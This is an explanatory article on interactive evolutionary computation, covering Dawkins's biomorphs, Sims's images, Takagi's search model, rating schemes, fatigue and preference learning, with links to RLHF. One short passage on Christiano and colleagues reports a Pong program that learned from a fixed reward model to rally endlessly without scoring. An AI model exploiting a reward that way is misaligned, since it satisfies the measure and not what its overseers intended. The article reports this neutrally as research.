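# Eliciting human preferences by choosing among candidates, and what the choices reward when criteria are vague

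## Choosing among candidates instead of stating a goal

In interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), a family of methods dating from the 1980s, a computer proposes variations of an image, sound, design or other work, and a person picks the ones to develop further. The person does not have to describe the result beforehand. Engineers now use a related method to train AI models. They collect people's choices between a model's outputs and train a second model to predict those choices.

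The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind to show how small changes add up in evolution. It breeds symmetrical stick drawings, which Dawkins calls biomorphs in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Each drawing starts as a line that splits in two, then each branch splits again, and so on. Nine whole numbers, the drawing's "genes", control the details. One gene sets how many times the branches split, while others affect their angles and lengths. The program copies a drawing several times, raising or lowering a single gene by one in each copy, and shows all the copies on the screen. The person picks one, and the program makes the next set from it. Dawkins's later account, *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, describes the parent in the middle of the screen with its offspring around it. When the user clicked on one of the offspring, it glided to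 the centre and became the new parent.

Each step changes a drawing only slightly, but the choices accumulate. With nine genes that can each change in two directions, a drawing has 18 possible offspring, 324 grandchildren and 5,832 great-grandchildren (ignoring changes that cancel out). Dawkins had hoped for willows, cedars and perhaps deer antlers, but one line of descent printed in the book runs from a single dot to an eight-legged "insect" in 29 generations. At some point he noticed a faint likeness to an insect, and from then on he picked whichever offspring looked most like one.

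### Why choose instead of specifying

The same chapter also describes a program that doesn't need a person to choose. It starts from 28 random characters, copies them with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles a line from *Hamlet*, and repeats. Three runs reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. The program can select the copies itself because Dawkins supplied the target line, and resemblance between two strings of letters is easy to count.

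There was no such count for "looks like an insect". Dawkins considered having the computer choose the biomorphs, but decided that the necessary pattern-recognition software was beyond both him and his 64-kilobyte machine. Ordinary software can now recognise insects. The choice is harder to automate when the standard is one person's taste, or an impression that the person wants to create but can't put into numbers. The graphics researcher Karl Sims had such cases in mind in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), where he left the judging to a human because the visual success of an image is difficult to measure automatically.

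The problem arises in engineering as well as art. Takagi (2002), in the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, gives the example of hearing aids. A technician normally measures the patient's hearing, compares it with healthy hearing and adjusts the device to compensate. But only the wearer knows how the result sounds. With IEC, the wearer listens to and judges different settings, and the computer uses those judgements to adjust the device.

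Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, points out that artists ordinarily both make changes and judge whether the changes are improvements. In Dawkins's program, the computer makes random changes and the person only chooses among the results. Dorin (2001), in *Aesthetic Fitness and Artificial Evolution for the Selection of Imagery*, gives this as one reason for the technique's popularity, since a user needs a critical eye but no understanding of how the images are produced.

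Choosing among candidates doesn't help everyone. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Hideyuki Takagi, 2001) reports an experiment in which people lit a computer-generated figure with three lamps to create a particular impression. Some lighting came from adjusting the lamps by hand and some from choosing among schemes that the computer evolved. Choosing helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but it made no significant difference for experienced designers, who had explicit intentions and could carry them out quickly by hand. The case for choosing is therefore strongest when a person can judge a result but can't specify or build it.

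### The vocabulary of evolutionary search

A *candidate* is one of the outputs that a person judges, such as a single biomorph. The *candidate set* is all the candidates on the screen, and the *chooser* is the person whose selections steer the system. *Fitness* is the score that determines which candidates become *parents*, from which the program makes new candidates. In the *Hamlet* program, fitness is resemblance to the line. In the biomorph program, it has only two values, picked and not picked, and Takagi notes that researchers call this simplest form of IEC "simulated breeding". A *generation* is one round of showing candidates, selecting parents and making new candidates from them.

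Offspring have to differ from their parents or the search would stand still. *Mutation* is a random change to the numbers behind a candidate. Sims used it to breed three-dimensional plants, each of which grows from 21 genes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every gene $g_i$ the program draws a random number, and with probability $m$ it makes the change

$$g_i' = g_i + u, \qquad u \text{ drawn at random from } [-d,\, d],$$

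then brings the result back into the legal range if necessary. Otherwise it copies the gene unaltered. Sims found $m = 0.2$ and $d = 0.4$ useful, so about four of the 21 genes change in a typical offspring. These are enormous rates by biological standards. Dawkins gives the reason for his own high rate: the people at the screen won't wait a million generations for something to happen.

*Crossover* combines two parents. In the version that Sims used most, the program copies each gene from one parent or the other with equal probability. A chooser who likes the branching of one plant and the outline of another can mate them and hope that some offspring have both. The biomorphs had no crossover because each had a single parent, but Dorin mentions several later systems that added it.

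Populations are smaller when a person chooses among the candidates. Sims gives 100 to 1,000 or more candidates as the usual population for a genetic algorithm, the common kind of evolutionary search with a computed fitness. He showed 20 to 40 and let one or two of them breed, partly because a user can handle only so many on a screen. He also argued that when success depends on human opinion, there is no single best answer, and many different results may be worth having.

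### Two spaces and a target area

Takagi's 2001 survey covers about 250 papers and gives two definitions of IEC. In the narrow definition, an evolutionary algorithm optimises a system using a person's subjective evaluations of the system's outputs as the fitness values. The broad definition covers any evolutionary optimisation with an interactive interface between human and machine, so it would also cover a system in which a formula does the scoring and the user occasionally redirects the search. Most work called IEC fits the narrow definition, and the term has that sense from here on.

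The survey also contains a picture of how such a search works, and it is worth spelling out because so much depends on it. Takagi draws two spaces. The computer searches a *parameter space*, in which every point is a setting of the system's numbers: nine genes for a biomorph, or the coefficients of a sound filter. The chooser never sees those numbers. The chooser sees or hears the output, which makes an impression, and that impression is a point in a *psychological space* whose dimensions are whatever factors matter to the person. Somewhere in the same space lies the target, the impression that the chooser is after. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the parameters, $g(\theta)$ the output they produce, $\psi$ the impression the output makes, and $t$ the target. The chooser then judges

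$$D(\theta) = \text{distance}\big(\psi(g(\theta)),\, t\big),$$

and the computer looks for a $\theta$ that makes $D$ small.

Neither the computer nor the chooser could do this alone. The computer can change $\theta$ but has no access to $\psi$ or $t$. The chooser is assumed to have $t$, but usually doesn't know which change to $\theta$ would bring the output nearer to it. Many standard optimisation methods work out which way $D$ slopes and move downhill, but Takagi notes that these are useless here because nobody can compute a slope in a mental space. An evolutionary search needs only comparisons showing which candidates did better than others.

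People are also inconsistent judges. Takagi accepts that both the target and the chooser's sense of distance from it fluctuate, even when the chooser is trying to apply the same standard. In simulations he cites, which were based on measured fluctuations in human ratings, this had little effect on the search. According to the Japanese version, the main reason is that a fairly rough final result is acceptable.

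The optimum in IEC is, as Takagi puts it, "not a point but rather an area". If a chooser cannot tell two outputs apart, they are equally good, however much their parameters differ, so every output that the chooser would confuse with the best one is also a best one. Takagi's illustration suggests a different reason. A company looking for its next Toyota Camry or Honda Accord wants several designs that share the general impression of earlier models, whereas police assembling a picture of a suspect want one particular face. The company's designers can presumably tell the new cars apart, but their goal is loose enough for several designs to meet it.

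In both cases a wide target makes the search easier. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, because the people choosing get tired. With 20 candidates on the screen each time, they see at most 400, a tiny sample of most parameter spaces. That gives them a reasonable chance of finding a large area but very little chance of finding a single point.

### From breeding pictures to training models

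Sims extended the idea beyond stick figures. In his best-known system, an image's genes are a formula that calculates the colour of each pixel from its horizontal and vertical position. Mutation changes the formula. It may replace an absolute value with a cosine, or make the whole expression part of a longer one. Formulas can therefore grow, which expands the space of possible images, while a biomorph always has nine numerical genes. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations, which could mean only several minutes of choosing. Most users gave up trying to understand why a given formula produced a given picture.

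Two years later, Sims let a crowd do the choosing. The festival Ars Electronica (1993) describes an installation of 16 screens in an arc, where visitors stood on sensors in front of the images they found most interesting. The computer replaced the other images with offspring of the chosen ones. More recently, *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. It produces offspring by blending the noise used to generate two parent images, and each new population takes about 40 to 50 seconds to generate.

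Dawkins and Sims also saw that a computer might learn from people's choices. Dawkins mentioned in passing that a program could remember the qualities people had favoured and go on selecting for them. Sims proposed saving the choices from many sessions and building a system that would learn what makes an image successful and use that to generate new ones. He called this a difficult challenge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. In RLHF, that reward comes from a model of human choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and video games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which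 was better. A *reward model* learned to predict these answers, the program was trained to increase the predicted reward, and the person then compared new clips of its behaviour. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, although it was unclear how to write a reward for backflips by hand. With a language model, the candidates are answers to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

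RLHF and interactive evolution, the field that includes the biomorphs, share a problem and an idea more than a history. Christiano and colleagues list interactive evolution among their related work, including Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images together, but their method builds on earlier research on reinforcement learning from preferences.

IEC and RLHF also use a person's choices differently. In IEC, each choice directly steers one search, and the chooser sees every generation and can respond in the next round if the search goes wrong. In RLHF, each choice is training data for a model that then scores results in the person's place. Takagi had already drawn this contrast in 2001. He called it "synthetic" to put the person in the loop as a black box, and "analytical" to use a model of the person's judgement instead. He favoured the synthetic approach because he thought a perfect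 model of someone's preferences was hard to build. Christiano and colleagues had little alternative to building a model, because their programs needed far more practice than anyone could watch, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

The reward model therefore has to score behaviour that no person has looked at, and its mistakes can go unnoticed. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, from a simulated chooser that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. A chooser who kept seeing new clips during training could have picked something else.

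Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several pictures for each request. Lambert writes that the companies record which one the user selects and use these records to train their models, so each choice also has a small influence on what later users will see.

### What the method takes for granted

Every way of using the choices assumes that the chooser has a *criterion*, a property of a candidate that makes the chooser favour it, whether or not the chooser can name it. For Takagi, the criterion is closeness to the target $t$. Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, describes IEC as a way for people who cannot draw to make their mental images visible, which assumes that the image already exists. The people who built the early systems were less sure that choosers have such a target. Dawkins thought a chooser could select consistently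 for, say, likeness to a weeping willow, but found that in practice choosers were more often "capricious and opportunistic". Sims described some users as working towards a goal and others as following whatever looked interesting. *Aesthetic Selection*, a short account of Sims's images, goes further and calls the criteria whimsical, changing with every generation as new options appear. The simulations that Takagi cites are of limited help here because they deal with fluctuating ratings, not with a target that changes or never existed.

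The other assumption is that choosing by the criterion moves the search towards what the chooser wants. Dawkins's insects suggest that it doesn't always, although Bullock says that the drawings come to reflect the user's taste. When the insects first appeared, Dawkins's program couldn't record their genes, and he lost them. He tried to breed them again, knowing the genes he had started from and using pictures of the insects and of every form that had led up to them, so his criterion was about as clear as a criterion can be. Several times he seemed to be close, and each time the search then led away from them. He eventually found them, or something that looked the same, but he doubted that he could have done it without the pictures of the intermediate forms.

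## One round of selection, step by step

Dawkins's program needed one click per generation. In later systems people tick several candidates, rate each one or compare them two at a time, but the loop has hardly changed:

```
settings = N sets of random numbers
repeat:
    candidates = the image or sound that each set of numbers produces
    show the candidates to the chooser
    answer = the chooser's picks, ratings or comparisons
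    fitness = one score per candidate, worked out from the answer
    parents = sets of numbers with high fitness
    settings = offspring of the parents, by crossover and mutation
until the chooser is satisfied or gives up
```

The chooser judges the candidates and decides when to stop. The program uses only the scores to breed new candidates, not the reasons for them. If someone picks a sofa for its colour, the whole sofa gets a high score, and its shape spreads to the next generation along with the colour.

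### Two generations of colours

*Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2007) uses a problem small enough to follow by hand, in which the user tries to breed the lightest colour. Each candidate is a colour defined by three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255 and is written as eight binary digits. The paper's program showed eight colours at a time, but the invented example here uses four. Crossover treats each number as one gene, and a mutation flips a single binary digit. The chooser picks the two lightest colours, which get a fitness of 1, and the other two get 0.

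| Generation | Colour | Red | Green | Blue | Origin | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brick red | 200 | 60 | 40 | random | yes |
| 1 | Blue | 30 | 90 | 160 | random | no |
| 1 | Leaf green | 90 | 180 | 70 | random | yes |
| 1 | Dark grey | 60 | 50 | 70 | random | no |
| 2 | Mustard yellow | 200 | 180 | 70 | red from brick red, the rest from leaf green | yes |
| 2 | Dark brown | 90 | 60 | 40 | red from leaf green, the rest from brick red | no |
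| 2 | Sea green | 90 | 180 | 168 | blue from brick red, the rest from leaf green, one digit flipped | yes |
| 2 | Red | 201 | 60 | 70 | blue from leaf green, the rest from brick red, one digit flipped | no |

One of the two flipped digits was worth 128 and raised the blue from 40 to 168. The other was worth 1, and nobody would notice the difference between a red of 200 and 201.

In the third generation, an offspring can combine the red value of the mustard yellow parent with the blue value of the sea green parent. Both parents have the same green value, so the result is (200, 180, 168), a pale beige lighter than anything in the first two generations. Ignoring mutation, each offspring has a one in four chance of getting this combination. With four offspring, the chance that at least one gets it is about 68%.

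Selection also eliminated a useful trait. A light colour needs plenty of blue, and the blue candidate in the first generation had the most. But it was dark overall, so the chooser passed over it and its genes disappeared. A high blue value returned only through a lucky mutation.

### Picking, rating, ranking and comparing

Picking favourites takes the least effort. The chooser looks over the whole set and clicks on one or a few. According to Takagi's survey, rating every candidate makes the search more effective than picking does, but tires people more. Picks alone don't show whether a favourite was excellent or just the best of a bad set, or whether the chooser nearly picked a rejected candidate or hated it.

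Rating gives the program a score for everything on the screen, but the chooser has to judge each candidate separately. Scores from different generations are also hard to compare, because people rate each candidate relative to the others in its generation. An image that gets a 5 early in the search might get a 3 later. People's ratings can also contradict their choices between the same two candidates. Some systems, such as *ParamExplorer* (2025), a framework for generative art, reduce the work by letting people rate only some of the candidates in each batch. If the batches become too alike, the *ParamExplorer* user can also step backwards in the program's timeline, which makes it explore more widely again.

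A full ranking avoids the question of what a 5 means, but it requires many comparisons. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 candidates, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so sorting all 16 can take 45 comparisons or more. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the candidates are. The second may be almost as good as the first or much worse.

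Comparing two candidates is an easier judgement, and a knockout tournament finds a winner among $n$ candidates in $n-1$ comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. For 16 candidates, that means 15 comparisons. Takagi warns that only the winner's place is reliable. Even if the chooser is perfectly consistent, the second-best candidate reaches the final only if it starts in the opposite half of the draw from the best one, which has a probability of 8/15, or about 53%. There is a 1 in 15 chance that the two meet in the first round, in which case the second-best candidate ties with the worst.

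*Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) describes an earlier correction for this, in which the chooser also says how much better each winner is. A candidate that narrowly loses to the eventual champion then keeps a high score, but the chooser has to give a rating in every comparison.

Takagi and Pallez's own method doesn't use a tournament. For each parent candidate, the program takes the difference between two other candidates, adds a multiple of it to a third, and crosses the result with the parent. The chooser compares this offspring with its parent, and the better one survives. A generation of 16 therefore needs 16 comparisons. Takagi and Pallez tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences were defined by a mathematical function with four overlapping peaks. With three parameters to set, it did significantly better than the alternatives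 after about the 10th generation. With five to ten parameters, this took until about the 40th, longer than most people would keep going. The version they tested also uses the best candidate in the population to build offspring, but comparing each offspring only with its parent doesn't identify that candidate.

### Five levels or a hundred

On a 100-level scale, a chooser has to decide whether a face deserves 62 or 63 points, a difference nobody can reliably judge. Takagi proposed using five or seven levels instead. With fewer levels, though, candidates of somewhat different quality get the same score, so the program can't favour the better one.

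Takagi (1996), in *System Optimization Without Numerical Target*, reports a test of whether coarse scales are easier to use. Eighteen people bred a line drawing of a face to match one they had in mind. They judged the coarse scale significantly better than the fine one when the fine-scale version showed the faces one at a time, but not when it showed them all together. A version that let people use either scale did significantly better than the coarse scale alone. So there is good evidence that fine ratings are a burden, but some of that burden seems to come from remembering faces no longer on the screen.

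Takagi used simulations to test how the rounding affects the search. Coarse scores noticeably slowed the search only in runs of several tens or hundreds of generations. Over the first 10 or 20 generations, which is as far as people usually get, the effect was too small to matter. Ohsaki, Takagi and Ohya (1998) reached the same conclusions about stress and speed, also using a face-drawing task.

Researchers simulate the chooser because, as Takagi and Pallez point out, no person can make thousands of judgements under identical conditions. A simulated chooser can use 100 rating levels because it has an exact score for every candidate. A person's choice between 62 and 63 is mostly noise, so people probably lose even less by switching to five levels than the simulations suggest.

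### Sounds and films

A chooser can look back and forth between 20 pictures but has to hear 20 sounds one at a time, comparing each with the memory of earlier ones. According to Takagi, memory limits how many sounds or films a candidate set can contain. The same problem arises with pictures that are too large or detailed to fit on the screen together.

Choosing by ear can still work. In Watanabe and Takagi's *Recovering System of the Distorted Speech using Interactive Genetic Algorithms* (1995), three people bred filters to repair distorted speech, and 32 listeners judged the results. According to Takagi's 1996 paper, the listeners compared the distorted speech with nine repaired versions, one each from the 10th, 20th and 40th generations of each person's run, and significantly preferred all nine. Ten generations were therefore enough for an improvement that other people could hear, but these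 comparisons don't show whether later filters were better than earlier ones.

Takagi's survey also covers several experiments on how to present sounds. If every filter processes the same recording throughout, the results are easy to compare but people get bored. Using a different recording for each filter is less boring but makes the results harder to compare. The best solution was to use one recording for a whole generation and change it for the next. It also helped to let people replay the best candidate so far, because they no longer had to remember it. However, a single play button that moved on to the next sound after each rating worked better than 20 buttons that let people replay any sound.

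GenJam, a program that improvises jazz, collects the listener's ratings while the music plays. The listener presses one button when something sounds good and another when something sounds bad. This saves time and gives the program ratings of individual phrases instead of one score for the whole melody.

People can watch two short films side by side, so paired comparison suits films better than rating a large set. Another option is to show each film as still pictures. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, bred soft-bodied virtual creatures and asked people which of two moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Each creature was shown as a row of four snapshots, with one row above the other. People didn't have to remember the movements, but they had to imagine what happened between the snapshots.

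### Clicks and glances

Some systems use people's ordinary behaviour instead of asking them for a judgement. Takagi describes a program that designs web banners and breeds new ones from those that customers click on most often. The customers may not know they are choosing. Their clicks show which banners attract attention, which aren't necessarily the ones they like.

Pallez and colleagues proposed using people's gaze. An eye tracker would record how long the user looks at each candidate ($d$), how many times the eyes move to it ($t$) and the average width of the pupil while looking at it ($p$), as a sign of mental effort. The program would then estimate the fitness as

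$$\hat f = \alpha d + \beta t + \gamma p,$$

with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ found by experiment. The user would only have to look at the screen and say when to move on, and the researchers expected this to at least double the number of generations that a person could manage.

The researchers had no eye tracker, so users moved the mouse to wherever they were looking. This was tedious and left out pupil measurements. The colours did become lighter over the nine generations they show, but users could also click on a favourite, and mouse movements can't show whether people look longer at what they prefer. Because eyes also move for reasons other than preference, the researchers left the middle of the screen empty. People's eyes would cross it whenever they compared colours on opposite sides, which would have raised the score of anything placed there.

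### Why people stop after 10 or 20 generations

Takagi and Pallez describe 10 to 20 candidates per generation and 10 to 20 generations as common. A computer with a formula for fitness can easily run 1,000 or 10,000 generations. Screen size limits the number of candidates, or the chooser's memory does if the candidates are sounds, and tiredness and boredom limit the number of generations. The two limits make each other worse because having few candidates slows the search, and slow progress is tiring.

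The experiment by Miyazaki and colleagues required many more judgements than usual. Each of nine students made 600 choices, in 20 generations of 30 paired comparisons, and after every choice described the feature that had mattered most. Afterwards the students tended to report being more tired and less able to concentrate. Most found the repetition a burden, although they generally thought the task was interesting. They also tended to feel that the later creatures matched the word better, even though nobody had told them that the creatures were evolving. The study didn't measure how consistent the choices were, so it can't show when tiredness began to affect the choices.

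Short runs are often enough, because an evolutionary search usually makes its largest gains early. Takagi mentions an experiment in which children chose among moving Lego robots. With only nine robots in each generation, interesting movements appeared after five to seven generations.

A program can reduce the work for a tired chooser by learning to predict their scores and showing only the promising candidates, or by letting them lock features that are already right. Several people can also share the work. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) explains that fatigue kept runs short when most systems had a single user. Picbreeder got around this by letting visitors continue from images that other people had bred.

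AI models can also do the choosing. In *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), Google's Gemini model selects the parents for abstract evolutionary art. The researchers instructed it to argue for each image before selecting any. The order of the images can influence the answer, so they repeated the test 20 times and shuffled the images each time.

Miyazaki and colleagues also had an AI model, a small version of Gemma 3, make the choices. On the same pairs from the first generation, the model and the students agreed 43% of the time for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly", where guessing would give 50%. The final creatures were still broadly similar. For example, both bred roughly square creatures for "solemnly". A model like this may be good enough if any sensible reading of the word is acceptable, but it is a poor substitute for one person's taste. Another student might have disagreed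 with the first just as often, but the experiment couldn't test this because only one person judged each set of pairs.

### How much information a choice carries

Because people make so few choices, it matters how much a program can learn from each one. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in an answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. A choice of one candidate from 15 has 15 possible outcomes and therefore carries at most

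$$\log_2 15 \approx 3.9 \text{ bits}.$$

Twenty such picks carry at most $20 \times \log_2 15 \approx 78$ bits, because there are $15^{20}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, possible sequences of picks. They carry less if the program could have predicted some of the picks or if the chooser made some carelessly.

Other answers have higher limits:

| Answer to one set of 15 candidates | Most information it can carry |
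|---|---|
| One favourite | 3.9 bits |
| Five favourites | 11.6 bits |
| Knockout tournament (14 comparisons) | 14 bits |
| Any number of favourites | 15 bits |
| Ratings on 5 levels | 34.8 bits |
| Complete ranking | 40.3 bits |
| Ratings on 7 levels | 42.1 bits |
| Ratings on 100 levels | 99.7 bits |

The last figure is misleading. If people can tell only five grades apart, their ratings on a 100-level scale contain about 35 bits of information about the candidates, and the rest is noise. A paired comparison carries at most one bit, so the students in the experiment by Miyazaki and colleagues could have supplied up to 600 bits. That is nearly eight times as much as 20 picks from 15 candidates, but it took 30 times as many choices.

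Seventy-eight bits are more than enough to specify a colour, which takes 24 in the example above. They could also set each of 20 numbers to one of 15 levels. But a small colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits uncompressed. Twenty picks can't determine an image like that, so nearly everything in it has to come from the program that draws it.

### Starting from plausible images

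Early systems for breeding pictures drew whatever their random numbers or formulas produced. Someone who wanted a shoe might have spent the whole run trying to get anything that looked like one. An image generator trained on photographs of shoes turns almost any set of random numbers into a plausible shoe, so the chooser only has to pick among shoes.

Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, used a generative adversarial network, an early type of image generator that trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. After training, the first network turned 20 random numbers into a picture of a shoe, a face or a chair, and these numbers served as the genes. The user saw 20 images, clicked on any that looked promising and set the amount of mutation with a slider. If the user picked three, the next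 generation contained those three, 15 offspring from crossover and two new images.

Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate one shoe and one face, using at least ten generations for each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their success at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Later they picked the best image from a shuffled set of all their selections. On average, the best image came 79% of the way through the run for faces and 56% for shoes. The face searches were probably still making progress near the end. Many volunteers had found their shoe within a few generations and continued only because the instructions required ten.

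However, the face was harder to match than the shoe. The target shoe was an output of the generator, so the system could produce it. The target face could be any public-domain photograph, or the volunteer's own, and there may have been no set of 20 numbers that would reproduce it. People also notice small differences between faces more readily than between shoes.

Only about a quarter of the volunteers picked the images that looked most like the target overall. More than half collected separate traits, such as a hairstyle from one image and a face shape from another, and hoped that crossover would combine them. The program treated all these clicks alike. It also mutated the chosen images, so a good one could disappear, and volunteers asked for a way to keep their best image while they tried something riskier.

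People can also adjust such a generator's numbers directly instead of choosing among its outputs. In *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), 22 people tried to design the "coolest" game level they could, by their own idea of cool. They slightly preferred adjusting the numbers to evolving levels by choice alone, and liked having both methods best.

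When a generator works from a written description, the first candidates already meet part of the chooser's request. In *Evolutionary Retrofitting*, Videau, Zameshina and colleagues (2024) generated 15 images from the same text and had the user click on the best five. A small neural network learned to separate these five from the other ten. The program then searched for new starting noise that this network would classify as good, beginning with a patchwork of the noise that had produced the chosen images. In one test, the text described the AI researcher Yann LeCun fighting tentacles in the jungle. Tentacles appeared in 4 or 5 of the first 15 images and, after one round of picks, in 10 of the next 14.

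The researchers were surprised that so little feedback could have such an effect. The noise consists of 16,384 numbers, while a choice of five images from 15 carries at most 11.6 bits (slightly more here, because the program also used the position of each click). But the generator could already draw tentacles, so the picks only had to make them more common, not determine all those numbers. With a more famous person in the same scene, the generator did well from the start and had little room to improve. The number of successful images rose from 11 out of 14 to 12 and then 13. These are single batches, so luck may explain part of the improvement. The user also had a clear criterion, since it is obvious whether an image contains tentacles.

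*Diffusion Crossover*, the 2026 method that blends the noise behind two parent images, needed even fewer choices. The user picked two of ten images in each generation. In one run the goal was a thick, bold figure 5, and by the sixth generation most of the images had thick strokes. In the other run the goal was an L-shaped sofa with cushions, and by the seventh generation the sofas were consistently L-shaped. There are 45 ways to pick two images from ten, so each generation's picks conveyed at most 5.5 bits, for a total of at most about 27 bits in the first run and 33 in the second. The rest of the information came from the generators, one trained only on handwritten fives and the other only on sofas.

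The cushions were harder to control than the shape of the sofa. The method blends the parents' noise during the early steps of generation, which fix the overall shape, then adds fresh noise during the later steps, which fill in the details. The researchers were the only users, so the runs show that the method's designers could use it to reach a goal they had in mind, but not how it would work for other people. A run of 20 generations would involve about 15 minutes of waiting for new images.

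## Estimating what a person wants from their choices

The biomorph program used each click only to select a parent. A program can also use each click as evidence of how much the chooser values each candidate. With enough clicks, it can estimate how much the chooser would value candidates they have never seen, and show only the ones that look worth judging.

### From choices to hidden values

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the basic idea in 1927. Someone who compares two candidates has an impression of how good each one is, and these impressions vary from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever seems better at the time. If candidate A has the hidden value $u_A$ and the random variation is $\varepsilon_A$, the person picks A over B whenever $u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B$. Psychologists and economists call this a *random utility model*. If the variation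 follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a similar formula that is easier to calculate:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

If A's value is 1 higher than B's, the chooser picks A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every value leaves these percentages unchanged. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

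A program uses the formula in reverse to estimate values from choices. If someone picks A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate is that A's value is about 1 higher. If the person picks B over C equally often, the program puts A about 2 above C and predicts that the person would pick A over C 88% of the time, although they have never compared the two. With many candidates, no set of values matches all the results exactly, so the program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

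Inconsistency in people's choices helps us estimate how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. If someone always picked A over B, we would know that they prefer A but not by how much. But we can't tell from a 50% split whether they like both candidates equally or have no opinion about either.

For larger candidate sets, the usual formula is a rule named after the psychologist Duncan Luce:

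$$P(A \text{ from set } S) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}.$$

If three candidates have values 1, 0 and 0, the chooser picks the best one 58% of the time and each of the others 21%. With two candidates, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Showing 10 candidates out of 200

A *surrogate model* is trained on a chooser's past judgements to predict judgements they haven't made. Takagi describes two ways of building one for interactive evolution. One estimates a new candidate's score from how close its parameters are to those of candidates the chooser has already rated. The other trains a neural network on the ratings. The program can then breed 200 candidates, score them all with the model and show the chooser only the 10 that score highest.

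Simple distances can be misleading because some parameters matter more than others. In a drawing of a face, the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression much more than the hair and nose, but a simple distance counts them all equally. Ratings from different generations also follow different standards, which makes them harder to learn from.

In one system that Takagi describes, the program displayed the candidates roughly in order of their predicted scores, so that people only had to compare neighbours. The predictions were good in simulations, but the method didn't significantly reduce fatigue in real people. Although ordering the candidates makes comparison easier, people still have to look at and score each one.

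Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, ask much less of the user. The user picks the best candidate from a small part of a large population, and sometimes the worst as well. The program scores all the others by their similarity to these picks. This took about a tenth as many judgements as an ordinary interactive search. But the users were simulated, so the experiment couldn't measure fatigue, and the task was to breed strings of 100 binary digits with as many ones as possible. The method also can't score any candidate above the one picked as best, even if the user would like it better.

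### Choosing the next question

A surrogate model can also help a program decide what to ask next. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses comparisons to estimate the chooser's values and the uncertainty of each estimate, then shows the candidates with the greatest expected benefit.

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh developed such a method in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* for artists who want a computer-generated material to look right but don't understand the many parameters that control it. They combined Thurstone's formula with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar values. For each setting $x$, the model gives an estimated value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which is small near candidates the chooser has already compared and large far from them.

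The program then calculates how much each possible candidate is expected to improve on the best one so far. If the highest estimate so far is $\mu^*$, the *expected improvement* is

$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - \mu^*)\,\Phi(d) + s(x)\,\varphi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu(x) - \mu^*}{s(x)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose one candidate's estimate is 0.1 below the best, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's is 0.5 below with a standard deviation of 1. The second looks worse, but its expected improvement is 0.198, compared with 0.008 for the first, because so little is known about it that it could easily turn out to be much better. As the chooser answers more questions, the uncertainty shrinks and the program shows more candidates that it already expects to be good.

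Brochu and colleagues tested this on five people, who had to find a given material among 38. Each time, the program showed the material with the highest estimate so far next to a new one, and the person clicked on whichever looked more like the target. Over 50 trials, people needed an average of 8.6 clicks. They needed 17.9 when the program picked the new material by uncertainty alone, and 18.4 when it spread its picks across the range of materials. These two methods were hardly better than looking through the 38 pictures in random order, which would take 19 or 20 pictures on average. Both methods learn about everything the person might like, which takes more clicks than necessary if the aim is to find one good candidate.

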